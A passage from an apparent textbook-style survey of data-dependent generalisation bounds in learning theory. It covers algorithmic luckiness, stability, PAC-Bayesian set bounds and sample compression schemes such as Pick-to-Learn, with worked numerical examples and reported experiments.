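The lucky set of h includes every hypothesis in the class that is at least as lucky as h, whether or not the learning algorithm could return it. A support vector machine returns one classifier for each sample, but ω must account for all the others with at least the same margin. This breadth lets the bound hold for any algorithm that searches the class. *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes* (Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues, 2002) instead considers a learner that first uses the data to narrow the class and then minimises the empirical error within what remains. According to Philips, the proof collects the narrowed classes produced by every way of choosing m of the 2m examples as the training half. This collection is symmetric by construction, so there is no need to prove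 ω-smallness, but it can be very large if the narrowed class changes a lot from one half to another.

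## Algorithmic luckiness: counting only what the learner could return

Suppose two algorithms each return a linear classifier with a margin of 0.2 on the same sample. Classical luckiness gives both the same error bound, even if one algorithm searches all linear classifiers and the other can choose from only five.

Herbrich and Williamson object that bounds covering a whole class tend to be too pessimistic about a particular algorithm. They point out that researchers had proved that studying the class is equivalent to studying the algorithm directly only for algorithms that minimise the training error. In a 2001 conference paper and a longer 2002 article, they made luckiness a property of the algorithm and the sample, and counted only the hypotheses that the algorithm could have returned.

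### Rerunning the learner on the double sample

An algorithm is a function from samples to hypotheses. An algorithmic luckiness function L(A, z), again fixed in advance, assigns a number to each pair of an algorithm A and a training sample z.

The classical proof uses a double sample of 2m examples. For every possible ordering of these examples, we train A on the first m and record the hypothesis it returns and the luckiness of that training half. The lucky set of A consists of the hypotheses from the orderings whose training half is at least as lucky as the original one.

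An algorithm that always returns "no rain" has a lucky set with one member, however rich its hypothesis class. A learner that memorises its examples may return a different hypothesis for every training half, and there are about 2¹⁹⁹⁴ ways to choose 1,000 training examples from a double sample of 2,000. Counting only the algorithm's outputs therefore gives a useful bound only if the algorithm returns much the same hypotheses again and again, or if the luckiness condition rules out most of the runs.

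The size of the lucky set is its covering number at a scale τ. This is the smallest number of functions such that the losses of every hypothesis in the set differ from those of one of the functions by less than τ, on average over the 2m examples. For 0–1 loss and τ = 1/(2m), it is simply the number of behaviours. The luckiness function is ω-small at scale τ if, for every distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ over the double sample,

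covering number of the lucky set ≤ ω(L(A, z), m, δ, τ).

The classical condition also requires showing that a hypothesis that is lucky on m examples is still fairly lucky on 2m. Algorithmic luckiness does not require this, because L applies only to samples of size m. In the examples that Herbrich and Williamson work out, the limit on the count holds for every double sample, so they need no probability argument to establish it.

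The rest of the proof follows the classical one, except that orders of the 2m examples replace hypotheses. Among the orders whose lucky sets have covers of at most 2ᵈ functions, the cover for the least lucky order also covers the lucky sets of all the others, so the union bound has at most 2ᵈ terms.

### The two theorems

Fix a whole number d, and let h = A(z) be the hypothesis that the algorithm returns. If L is ω-small at scale 1/(2m) for 0–1 loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds: if h makes no training errors and ω(L(A, z), m, δ/4, 1/(2m)) ≤ 2ᵈ, then

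R(h) ≤ (2/m)(d + log₂(4/δ)).

The second theorem allows training errors and any loss between 0 and 1, with R and R̂ standing for average losses. If L is ω-small at scale τ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever ω(L(A, z), m, δ/4, τ) ≤ 2ᵈ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((8/m)(d + log₂(4/δ))) + 4τ.

The 4τ appears because replacing h with the nearest function in the cover can change the difference between its losses on the two halves by up to 2τ, and the ghost-sample step doubles this.

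The zero-error formula is the same as in classical luckiness, and the square-root term differs only by a constant factor, so any improvement must come from a smaller d. For the algorithm that always returns "no rain", d is 0, and if it makes no errors on 1,000 examples, the limit at δ = 0.05 is 1.3%. The holdout bound, which applies because the data did not influence the choice, gives 0.3%. The double-sample argument therefore makes the limit about four times as high, even though this algorithm can return only one hypothesis.

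| Bound | Hypotheses counted on the double sample | Does the count depend on the sample? | Does it depend on the algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC | The whole class | No | No |
| Classical luckiness | All in the class that are at least as lucky as the one returned | Yes | Only through the luckiness of the hypothesis returned |
| Algorithmic luckiness | Those the algorithm returns on training halves at least as lucky as the observed one | Yes | Yes |

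The VC bound is a special case in which the luckiness is minus the VC dimension of the class for every sample. Another possible luckiness function is minus the number of training examples needed to rebuild the hypothesis.

The theorems apply only to the hypothesis that A returns, so A must include everything the researcher did with the sample. A researcher who tries three algorithms and keeps the best has run a fourth algorithm, which has a larger lucky set. Alternatively, the researcher can bound each of the three separately and divide δ among them.

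### Uniformly stable algorithms

An algorithm is uniformly stable with parameter β if replacing one training example changes its loss on any possible example by at most β. Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff proved error bounds for uniformly stable algorithms in 2002, and algorithmic luckiness also gives a bound for these algorithms.

At most m replacements turn one half of the double sample into any other. The losses of any two hypotheses that the algorithm returns therefore differ by at most mβ on every example, and a single function covers the lucky set at any scale above mβ. So d is 0, and the second theorem gives

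R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((8/m) log₂(4/δ)) + 4mβ.

The bound is useful only if β shrinks faster than 1/m, a condition that Foster and colleagues call strong. Many stable algorithms, including standard methods for strongly convex optimisation, have a β of about 1/m. If β is exactly 1/m, the last term is 4 for every sample size, so the bound is vacuous.

Bousquet and Elisseeff's result is much better in this case. It is essentially the hypothesis set stability bound of Foster and colleagues with a single hypothesis in each set, so the term for random signs becomes β. With 1,000 examples, β = 1/1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound adds 11.7 percentage points to the empirical error. The covering argument does worse because it compares training halves that may share no examples and treats all m replacements as changing the loss in the same direction. Bousquet and Elisseeff instead used McDiarmid's inequality,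 which limits how far a function of many independent inputs strays from its average when no single input changes it much. The separate effects partly cancel, so their total grows with √m instead of m. β therefore only has to shrink faster than 1/√m, and a 2019 bound by Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák requires only that β tend to zero.

### Margin, sparsity and clustering in one bound

Herbrich and Williamson mainly apply algorithmic luckiness to the maximum-margin algorithm, using a luckiness function that combines the margin γ with measures of sparsity and clustering. Suppose all inputs have length 1 and the classifier's decision boundary passes through the origin. The classifier's weight vector w, also of length 1, is a weighted sum of training inputs, w = Σ αⱼxⱼ.

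- The sum a = Σ |αⱼ| measures sparsity, and is smaller when the classifier needs less total weight on the examples.
- The radius εᵢ measures clustering. It is the smallest radius at which i balls cover all the training inputs.

Let k be the smallest whole number i that satisfies i ≥ (εᵢa/γ)². The luckiness is −k, and the matching function is ω = (2em/k)²ᵏ.

The reason is that tightly clustered inputs can replace one another. A refinement of a theorem of Yuly Makovoz implies that some weight vector using at most k of the training inputs is close enough to w to classify the whole training half correctly. There are at most (2em/k)ᵏ ways to choose these inputs from the double sample. Each choice leaves a space of at most k dimensions, in which linear classifiers have at most (2em/k)ᵏ behaviours. Multiplying the two bounds gives ω. However, the proof sketch in the 2001 paper leaves one step open.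 It shows that the sparse classifier agrees with the original on the training half, but the two can still differ on ghost examples close to the boundary.

For the exact maximum-margin classifier, a equals 1/γ, so the condition becomes i ≥ εᵢ²/γ⁴. With a margin of 0.2 and no clustering, k can be as large as 625. The bound then falls below 1 at about 18,000 examples, compared with 1.1 million for the fat-shattering bound. If seven balls of radius 0.1 cover the training inputs, k is at most 7, and with 1,000 examples the bound is 28% before stratification. Small margins weaken the bound because the condition depends on the fourth power of γ, and at a margin of 0.01 without clustering, the fat-shattering bound needs fewer examples.

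### Stability of a whole set of hypotheses

Foster and colleagues' hypothesis set stability extends the argument with McDiarmid's inequality from single hypotheses to sets of hypotheses. It suits procedures with a stable first stage and an unstable second one. In distillation, for example, a researcher trains a large model and then picks a simpler one whose outputs are within a fixed distance of it. If replacing one training example barely changes the large model, it also barely changes the set of acceptable simple models. The researcher can then pick from that set by any method, even an unstable one. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound would require the final choice to be stable as well.

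Bagging is another case. The learner trains k predictors on random subsets of p examples each and averages them with weights that may depend on the data. Any one example appears in only a small share of the subsets, so replacing it has little effect on the average. Foster and colleagues show that the gap between true and empirical error tends to zero if p grows more slowly than √m and k grows faster than p, even if the underlying algorithm is unstable.

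This approach replaces ω-smallness with stability and a limit on how well the selected sets match random signs. Measuring that match still requires rerunning the learner on samples that mix training and ghost examples. Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, object that the number of training runs needed would be exponential in the sample size. Measuring the size of the lucky set would also take exponentially many runs, so a researcher has to bound it by theory.

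A closer descendant of algorithmic luckiness also reruns the algorithm but uses no luckiness function. Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity*, pair each of the m training examples with a ghost example and collect the hypotheses the algorithm returns on all 2ᵐ samples formed by choosing one example from each pair. They measure how well this collection can match random signs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the empirical error by at most four times the largest value of this measure over all double samples, plus √(8 ln(2/δ)/m). For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 17 percentage points.

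The maximum over double samples replaces ω, so a lucky sample no longer lowers the bound. Sachs and colleagues can replace the maximum with an average only when they bound the expected gap. If the algorithm is too unstable for McDiarmid's inequality to apply, the expected gap does not limit the gap on a particular sample. Their measure recovers earlier results for VC classes and sample compression, and greatly simplifies a proof for stochastic gradient descent on smooth, strongly convex losses.

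### A prior over sets

Another way to avoid the reruns is to measure only the set that the algorithm produced and add a separate term for that set's dependence on the data. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues, 2024) does this by applying PAC-Bayesian theory to random sets. Its main example is the trajectory of a training run, meaning all the parameter settings the run passes through. A bound on the worst gap along the trajectory still holds if the researcher uses the data to decide when to stop.

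Before seeing the data, the researcher states a prior, a probability distribution over possible sets. The algorithm and the sample then determine a posterior distribution over sets. The KL divergence between them, the expected log ratio of posterior to prior density, measures how far the data moved the algorithm. Write Rad(W) for the average, over random signs, of the closest match between the signs and the losses of hypotheses in W on the training sample. For a loss between 0 and 1 and any λ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

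average worst gap in W ≤ average of 2 Rad(W) + (KL + ln(1/δ))/λ + 9λ/(8m),

where both averages are over sets W drawn from the posterior. If the divergence is 10 and λ has its best value, the last two terms add 24 percentage points for 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05. When every set contains just one hypothesis, the method reduces to ordinary PAC-Bayesian theory.

This result requires neither ω-smallness nor stability, but the researcher must find a prior that keeps the divergence small and a way to calculate or bound that divergence. Dupuis and colleagues manage this for Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, where the size of the gradients along the trajectory limits the divergence. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, describe such divergence terms as essentially intractable for deep networks trained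 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent or Adam. They recommend the PAC-Bayesian bounds when a good prior is available, and otherwise regard stability as the only known approach for optimisers like Adam.

Tuci and colleagues take that approach, replacing the divergence with a stability parameter β for the whole trajectory, averaged over the algorithm's random choices. If J divides m, the expected worst gap is at most 2Jβ plus twice the expected Rad of the trajectory, measured on J fresh examples. A larger J makes it harder for the trajectory to match random signs but increases the effect of instability. With J = 1 the result is essentially a classical stability bound, and with J = m and a fixed class it is the standard bound for that class.

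Tuci and colleagues estimated the bound for an image model and a graph network, each in four training configurations. The estimates ranged from 48% to 105%, while the measured worst gaps were between 4.6 and 12.8 percentage points. Two of the eight estimates were vacuous, and each was 8 to 15 times the corresponding measured gap. These estimates are optimistic, because β should cover every possible example and they checked only 500 held-out ones. The theorem bounds only the gap averaged over samples, so it has no confidence parameter. When β is about 1/m, their bounds based on the geometry of the trajectory shrink roughly as m^(−1/3), more slowly than the usual m^(−1/2).

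### Counting classes instead of hypotheses

Pour and Ben-David start from a collection of hypothesis classes and count how many of them the sample can tell apart. Two classes are equivalent on a sample if they allow the same patterns of labels on every subset of it. Let g(m) be the largest number of non-equivalent classes on any m inputs. For their learner, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error is at most the following quantity for every class H in the collection:

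lowest true error in H + O(√(((v + ln g(2m)) ln² m + ln(1/δ))/m)),

where v is the VC dimension of H. In a second version, v is the VC dimension that H typically has on samples from the actual distribution, and the count of classes is likewise a typical value.

A hierarchical clustering of the inputs shows how small g can be. Each level of the hierarchy defines a class whose hypotheses give all inputs in a cluster the same label. The hierarchy may have millions of levels, but moving to a coarser level changes how the sample points are grouped only if it merges clusters that contain them. This can happen at most m − 1 times, so g(m) is at most m. For 1,000 inputs, ln g is at most 6.9. This term is the same for every class, whereas structural risk minimisation gives each class a weight in advance.

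The result needs no luckiness function or smoothness condition, and it allows training errors. It requires a collection for which g grows slowly. This condition is sufficient for learning but not necessary, since Pour and Ben-David also construct an easily learned collection for which g is 2ᵐ. The guarantee applies only to a purpose-built learner, which trains on many subsets of the sample, estimates the error of each resulting predictor on the examples left out, and favours predictors that needed only a small subset. The guarantee's constants are unspecified, so it gives no numerical limit.

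## Sample compression: the unused examples as a test set

Some hypotheses depend on only a few of the training examples. In a 1995 article, Floyd and Warmuth describe a learner that looks for an unknown upright rectangle in the plane, where points inside the rectangle are labelled positive and points outside are labelled negative. The learner keeps the topmost, bottommost, leftmost and rightmost positive points and returns the smallest upright rectangle that contains them. Given 1,000 examples, it would return the same rectangle from those four alone, so the other 996 can serve as a test set even though nobody set them aside beforehand.

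A compression scheme consists of two functions that the researcher fixes before seeing the sample. The compression function picks a subset of the training examples, called the compression set, and the reconstruction function turns that subset into a hypothesis. Littlestone and Warmuth (1986), in *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*, showed that a class of hypotheses is learnable if it has a suitable compression scheme. Their bounds depend on the size of the compression set instead of the VC dimension, and the proofs are simpler.

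### From a fixed subset to a chosen one

Suppose we choose d positions in a sample of m examples before drawing it, say the first ten of 1,000. The examples there determine a hypothesis, and the other m − d examples are independent of it, so they form an ordinary holdout set. If the hypothesis has a true error above ε, the probability that it makes no errors on them is at most (1 − ε)^(m−d).

The learner, however, picks the positions after seeing the whole sample. There are C(m, d) ways to pick them, and each way gives a hypothesis with its own holdout. By the union bound, the probability that any of these hypotheses has a true error above ε and no errors on its own holdout is at most

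C(m, d) (1 − ε)^(m−d).

The union bound works here even if the hypothesis class is infinite, because it runs over sets of positions rather than hypotheses, and we can list those sets in advance.

Graepel, Herbrich and Shawe-Taylor, in *Generalisation Error Bounds for Sparse Linear Classifiers*, take this lemma from Floyd and Warmuth and combine it with the stratification lemma, because the learner usually discovers d only at the end. With equal shares for m possible sizes, every hypothesis that makes no training errors and has a compression set of size d satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

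R(h) ≤ (ln C(m, d) + ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − d).

For 1,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and d = 10, the three terms in the numerator are 53.9, 6.9 and 3.0, and the limit is 6.4%. A fixed holdout of about 46 examples without an error would give the same limit. The hypothesis makes no errors on the 990 unused examples, but this is much weaker evidence than a fixed holdout of that size would give, because the learner could choose among 2.6 × 10²³ subsets. With d = 2 the limit is 2.3%, which corresponds to a fixed holdout of 130. The rectangle learner never needs more than four examples, so it can skip the stratification, and its limit is 2.8%.

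The holdout of 200 examples gave 1.5%, which is lower than any of these. But that figure applies to a hypothesis trained on 800 examples, while the compression bound applies to one chosen using all 1,000.

Compression does not help the parity learner, which needs 990 independent examples to find the hidden subset. This leaves only ten to test the result, and the bound is vacuous.

### Stating the expected sparsity in advance

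Equal shares suit a researcher who has no idea how large the compression set will be. Graepel and colleagues instead let the researcher choose a number s between 0 and 1, the expected fraction of examples that the learner will not need. The share for size d is then the binomial probability C(m, d) s^(m−d) (1 − s)^d, divided by 1 − sᵐ to exclude d = 0. The binomial coefficient cancels the one from the union bound, leaving

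R(h) ≤ ln(1/s) + (d ln(1/(1 − s)) + ln(1 − sᵐ) + ln(1/δ))/(m − d).

Here, a wrong guess about the size of the compression set can raise the limit much more than a good guess lowers it. If the researcher expects the learner to use ten of the 1,000 examples (s = 0.99) and it does, the limit is 6.0%, slightly lower than with equal shares. If the researcher expects 100 and the learner uses ten, the limit is 13.2%. If the researcher expects ten and the learner uses 100, the limit is 52%, compared with 37% for equal shares.

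Graepel and colleagues also describe a more general prior. Their linear classifiers are weighted sums of training inputs, so the classifiers depend on the sample, but one can list the weight vectors and fix their prior probabilities before seeing the data. If a weight vector has prior probability P and d non-zero entries, and its classifier makes no training errors, then the classifier's true error is at most (ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ))/(m − d).

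### Why the double sample gives a higher limit

Algorithmic luckiness can also use sparsity, with minus the size of the compression set as the luckiness function. On a double sample of 2,000 examples, a learner that needs at most ten can return at most as many hypotheses as there are subsets of ten or fewer, which is just under 2⁸⁸. With 500 equal shares, the zero-error formula gives

(2/1,000)(88 + log₂(80) + log₂(500)) = 20.7%.

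This is 3.2 times the compression bound of 6.4%. Nearly all of the gap comes from the factor of 2.9 that the ghost sample and the coin tosses introduce. The double sample also contains about a thousand times as many subsets of ten as the training sample, which adds 7 to the numerator. The proof without compression needs a ghost sample because the learner has used every real example, whereas a compression scheme leaves real examples unused, so the holdout argument applies to them directly.

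With training errors, the comparison is less one-sided. A hypothesis that makes q errors on the whole sample may make all of them on the m − d unused examples, where its error rate is then q/(m − d), or m/(m − d) times the empirical error. In the square-root form, the bound becomes

R(h) ≤ (m/(m − d)) R̂(h) + √((ln C(m, d) + ln m + ln(1/δ))/(2(m − d))).

Graepel and colleagues' bound has a further ln m because they also stratify over the number of errors. The holdout argument makes this unnecessary, since it already allows for any number of errors. If the compression set is half the sample, the factor m/(m − d) is 2, and an empirical error of 30% becomes 60% even before adding the complexity term. The double-sample bound has no such factor because its proof compares two halves of m examples each, so it never has to remove the compression set from the training half.

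But with the constants given earlier, this advantage never makes the luckiness bound the tighter of the two. For d = 10, the square-root term adds 18 percentage points to the compression bound and 91 to the luckiness bound. The luckiness term drops below 1 only when the compression set is less than about 1.5% of the sample, where the factor m/(m − d) is at most 1.015.

### A large margin guarantees a sparse solution

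The perceptron algorithm builds a linear classifier. It starts with a zero weight vector and goes through the examples in a fixed order. Whenever it misclassifies an example, it adds that input to the weights if the label is +1 and subtracts it if the label is −1. It repeats the pass until it classifies every example correctly.

In the early 1960s Novikoff and others proved a limit on the number of mistakes the perceptron algorithm makes. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1 and some weight vector w* of length 1 classifies the sample with margin γ. The perceptron's own weight vector w starts at zero, and the algorithm corrects it after each mistake. Each correction increases w · w* by at least γ, so after t mistakes w · w* is at least tγ. Each correction also increases the squared length of w by at most 1, because the algorithm only makes corrections for examples on the wrong side of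 the boundary, so the length of w is at most √t. Since w · w* cannot exceed the length of w, tγ ≤ √t, and t is at most 1/γ².

Only the examples that caused mistakes enter the weights. If we run the perceptron again on those alone, in the same order, it makes the same mistakes and returns the same classifier. They are therefore a compression set with at most 1/γ² members. With a margin of 0.2, the set has at most 25 examples, and for a sample of 1,000 the compression bound on the error is 12.7%. For the same margin, the algorithmic luckiness bound needed a sample of about 18,000 to get below 1.

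The margin in this result is that of the best classifier, not the one the perceptron returns. Graepel and colleagues point out that the perceptron's own margin is likely to be much smaller, yet the existence of a wide-margin classifier is enough to guarantee a low error for the perceptron's solution. They add that this guarantee is mostly better than the bounds then available for the support vector machine. This undermines the view that the returned classifier's own margin controls its error, but margins still matter because the guarantee requires that a wide-margin classifier exists.

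The result applies only if some classifier separates the sample without errors, and its guarantee weakens quickly as the margin shrinks. At a margin of 0.08, the perceptron may need 156 examples, and the bound on its error rises to 52%. After running the algorithm, a researcher can get a tighter bound by counting the examples it used, which may be far fewer than 1/γ².

Littlestone and Warmuth also asked whether every learnable class has a compression scheme. Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, proved that every class of finite VC dimension has one, with a size that depends only on the dimension but is exponential in it. For dimension 10, a compression set of 2¹⁰ examples would be larger than the sample of 1,000, so the theorem does not give a useful bound here.

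### Learners that ignore the unused examples

The union bound counts all 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of ten examples, although the learner selects only one. For many learners, most of the resulting increase in the bound is unnecessary. A compression function is preferent if deleting examples outside the compression set never changes which examples it selects. The rectangle learner is preferent because the points in the middle don't affect which four are outermost. Some researchers call this property stability, but it differs from the uniform stability of Bousquet and Elisseeff.

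Suppose we fix a number n in advance, say 500, and pick 500 of the 1,000 examples at random. The chance that they include the whole compression set is C(n, d)/C(m, d), which for d = 10 is about 1 in 1,070. If they do, preference ensures that the learner would have selected the same ten from these 500 alone. The other 500 are then a holdout, and adding any of them to the first 500 would not change the compression set. If a new example would change it with probability above ε, all 500 leave it unchanged with probability at most (1 − ε)⁵⁰⁰. So the probability that the learner ends up with such a set of ten is at most 1,070 (1 − ε)⁵⁰⁰. Preference therefore reduces the factor from 2.6 × 10²³ to 1,070, but the holdout is smaller.

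A consistent learner changes its compression set whenever it meets an example that its hypothesis gets wrong, so this also limits the true error:

R(h) ≤ (ln(C(m, d)/C(n, d)) + ln(1/δ))/(m − n).

For d = 10 and n = 500, the limit is 2.0%. The bound holds for every d up to n without stratification, because the learner selects only one compression set from the 500 examples, so the probabilities of the different sizes sum to at most 1.

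Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, developed a theory of how likely a new example is to change the compression set. Their bound spreads δ over all values of n instead of relying on one, which makes it useful for large and small compression sets alike. It comes from an equation that we can rewrite in terms of coin tosses. Let K be the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The limit is the value of ε at which

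mε · P(K = d) = δ · P(K > d).

For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this gives the last column below.

| Size of compression set | Sparsity luckiness | Compression, any learner | Compression, preferent learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.3% | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 20.7% | 6.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 | 41.3% | 12.7% | 4.2% |
| 100 | vacuous | 36.9% | 13.2% |

With up to five examples in the compression set, the preferent bound is below the 1.5% bound from a holdout of 200 examples. A fixed test set of 1,000 with ten errors would give a bound of 1.7%, compared with 2.2% for ten retained examples, so retaining an example raises the bound roughly as much as making an error. The perceptron is also preferent if a random tag on each example determines the order in which it processes them, since examples that caused no mistake do not affect its updates. With a margin of 0.2, its bound therefore falls from 12.7%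 to 4.2%.

In *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) gave a short counting proof of this bound and showed that its confidence level cannot be improved. The argument with 500 examples is modelled on their proof. To show that the confidence level is tight, they draw numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and sort them. The learner keeps the smallest number if it is below a first threshold, then the next if it is below a second, and so on, stopping at the first number that is not below its threshold. If the thresholds lie just above the bound's values for each size, the bound fails with probability arbitrarily close to δ. So no other bound for preferent learners can be lower at every size, though one can be lower at a particular size, as with the 2.0% for n = 500.

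The theory also covers training errors. If the compression set has ten members and the hypothesis errs on 20 of the other examples, the same equation applies with 30 in place of d. For 1,000 examples the limit is 4.9%, compared with 11.5% from the relative-entropy form of the general compression bound. In *Learning by Compression*, Garatti and Campi (2026) write k for this combined count and prove that the true error is at most k/m plus a margin that shrinks as 1/√m. The probability of a fixed event can be estimated at the same rate, so learning from the data does not slow down the estimation of the error. The earlier analysis had an extra factor of √(ln m). However, the explicit margin in their proof is 19 percentage points for 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, so the improvement is in the rate for large samples. They acknowledge that the 2023 bound is usually better for samples of moderate size.

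Garatti and Campi also show that the empirical error alone can be misleading. If the sample consists of random points on a circle and the learner returns the smallest convex region that contains them, the empirical error is always 0. But a new point on the circle almost certainly falls outside the region, so the true error is 1. Every sample point is a corner of the region and belongs to the compression set, so k/m is also 1.

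### Turning any learner into a compression scheme

Most training methods for neural networks use every example and have no natural compression set. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, put an outer loop around the training method to create one. Pick-to-Learn starts with an initial hypothesis and an empty training set T, and then repeats these steps:

1. Find the example outside T on which the current hypothesis has the highest loss.
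2. Stop if the hypothesis is good enough on that example, for instance if it predicts the right label.
3. Otherwise add the example to T, retrain on T, and return to the first step.

When the loop stops, the hypothesis is good enough on everything outside T, and T is the compression set. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) proves that the procedure is preferent. The worst example at each step belongs to T, so if we delete some examples outside T, the loop still picks the same examples in the same order. This holds for any training method inside the loop.

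Paccagnan and colleagues tested Pick-to-Learn on MNIST images of handwritten digits, where the network had to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They split the training images into 60 separate samples of 1,000 and trained a network with three hidden layers of 600 units on each. They used another 10,000 images only to measure the error. They compared Pick-to-Learn with a holdout and a PAC-Bayesian method, using δ = 0.035. Each method used part of each sample for preliminary training, and the table gives the averages for the portion size that gave the best bound. In a second experiment, a small network predicted a noisy curve from 200 points, and a prediction counted as an error if it was off by more than 0.1.

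| Task | Method | Bound | Error on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1,000 examples | Pick-to-Learn | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| | Holdout | 12.9% | 7.9% |
| | PAC-Bayes | 17.7% | 8.8% |
| Curve, 200 examples | Pick-to-Learn | 17.2% | 6.4% |
| | Holdout | 25.0% | 17.3% |

On the digits, the holdout method gave the lowest bound, but Pick-to-Learn produced the best classifier. That classifier's error on fresh data was about the same whatever portion of the examples went to preliminary training, and it matched the error from ordinary training on all 1,000 examples, which leaves none for testing. The holdout method took 5 seconds per sample, compared with about two minutes for Pick-to-Learn.

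The curve experiment favours Pick-to-Learn on both counts, but part of the difference does not come from the bound. Ordinary gradient descent minimised an average loss, whereas Pick-to-Learn's outer loop kept adding points until every prediction was within 0.1. Paccagnan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large difference in error. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about certification than about the benefit of training towards the criterion used for evaluation.

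Their bound is also looser than it needs to be, because it limits the probability that a new example changes the compression set, which can be higher than the probability of an error. The loop may pick a new example that the final hypothesis would have classified correctly, for instance because an earlier hypothesis got it wrong. A better initial hypothesis can bring the two probabilities closer together, which is why the experiments began with preliminary training.

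### Messages and real-valued losses

A compression set is sometimes not enough to rebuild the hypothesis. A decision stump, for example, compares a single feature with a threshold. One training example can supply the threshold, but the reconstruction function also needs the choice of feature and the side of the threshold that is positive. A compression scheme can supply these in a message from a list fixed in advance. The union bound then covers every combination of subset and message, and a message with prior probability P adds ln(1/P) to the numerator. With 20 features there are 40 possible messages, so if all are equally probable, the message adds ln 40 ≈ 3.7. If a stump makes no errors on 1,000 examples, the bound on its error is 2.1%.

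Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2025), in *Sample Compression Unleashed*, extended compression bounds with messages to losses that are not just 0 or 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, let L̂ be the average loss on the unused examples and L the expected loss on a new one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every compression set of size d and every message satisfy

kl(L̂ ‖ L) ≤ (ln C(m, d) + ln(1/(ζ(d) P)) + ln(2√(m − d)/δ))/(m − d),

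where ζ(d) = 6/(π²(d + 1)²) is the share for size d. Compared with the 0–1 bound, the only new cost is ln(2√(m − d)), which is about 4 for 1,000 examples. The number of parameters in the model does not appear.

In one set of experiments, Bazinet and colleagues used Pick-to-Learn to train convolutional networks to tell two digits apart, with δ = 0.01. For 0 and 8, the compression set was 0.87% of the training sample, the new bound was 5.1%, and the preferent bound was 1.0%. For 4 and 9, the hardest of the five pairs, the new bound was 10.5% and the preferent bound was 2.5%. The preferent bound was four to five times lower than the new bound on every pair. Error on fresh data was 0.25% for 0 and 8 and 0.77% for 4 and 9, compared with 0.22% and 0.44% for networks trained on the full sample.

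The more general bound has the advantage of holding for all the hypotheses along the training run at once, so the researcher can go back to an earlier one with a smaller compression set and a few errors. For 4 and 9, choosing the hypothesis with the lowest bound reduced this bound from 10.5% to 8.6% but raised the error on fresh data from 0.77% to 1.13%.

The same method gave an upper limit of 13.9% on the error of DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, in telling positive from negative product reviews. Its error on fresh reviews was 5.6%, compared with 4.2% after ordinary training. Compression did less well on the full ten-digit MNIST task. Its bound on the cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident mistakes, was about 18 times the loss on fresh data, while a PAC-Bayesian method's bound was about 2.5 times its loss on fresh data. Bazinet and colleagues give two reasons.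 The PAC-Bayesian method minimises its bound directly, whereas Pick-to-Learn just adds the worst example, and the number of possible subsets grows rapidly with the size of the sample.

Decision forests for regression also lost accuracy. On data from a power plant, the bound on the typical error was 13.7 and the error on fresh data was 6.3, compared with an error of 3.6 for a forest trained in the ordinary way. These regression bounds assume a known maximum loss as well as independent sampling.

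### Learning several tasks in sequence

A network that learns one task after another tends to forget the earlier ones. A common remedy is to keep a small buffer of old examples and continue training on them. *Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning* (Comeau, Bazinet and colleagues, 2025) combines such a buffer with Pick-to-Learn. After each task, the algorithm fills the buffer with examples from outside the compression set. While learning later tasks, it adds buffered examples to the training set when the network's loss on them is too high.

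The final network depends on the data from every task. To bound its error on one task, Comeau and colleagues treat the data from the other tasks as given and ask which of this task's examples are needed to rebuild the network. They use two compression sets and a message. The second set and part of the message account for the buffer, and the rest of the message records how many steps the learner took on each task. Each example in the second set adds ln(T − 1) to the numerator, where T is the number of tasks, in addition to the term for selecting it. The bounds hold for all T tasks at once.

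In the experiments, the bounds were non-vacuous and tracked the errors on fresh data from task to task. They were tighter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, than on CIFAR-100, which has about 500. With five successive tasks from CIFAR-10, a vision transformer and no indication of which task an image came from, the algorithm reached an average accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 94.0% for ordinary replay and 95.0% for the best competing method. Its accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 2.1 percentage points on average, compared with 6.1 for ordinary replay. On a sequence of 40 harder tasks, the drop was 36 points. A bound computed after the last task accounts for such forgetting but does not prevent it.

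### Random messages

A message from a finite list cannot be an arbitrary real number. Leblanc, Bazinet and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations*, removed this restriction by combining compression with PAC-Bayesian theory. The researcher chooses a prior distribution over messages before seeing the sample. The learner then chooses a compression set and a posterior distribution, and draws the message at random from the posterior. The KL divergence between posterior and prior replaces ln(1/P) in the bound. Only the message is random here, whereas earlier PAC-Bayesian compression bounds also averaged over compression sets.

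If the message consists of b real numbers, the prior can be a standard normal distribution centred at zero, and the posterior the same distribution centred at a vector μ. The divergence is then half the squared length of μ. For compression sets of a fixed size c, the bound becomes

kl(L̂ ‖ L) ≤ (½|μ|² + ln C(m, c) + ln(2√(m − c)/δ))/(m − c),

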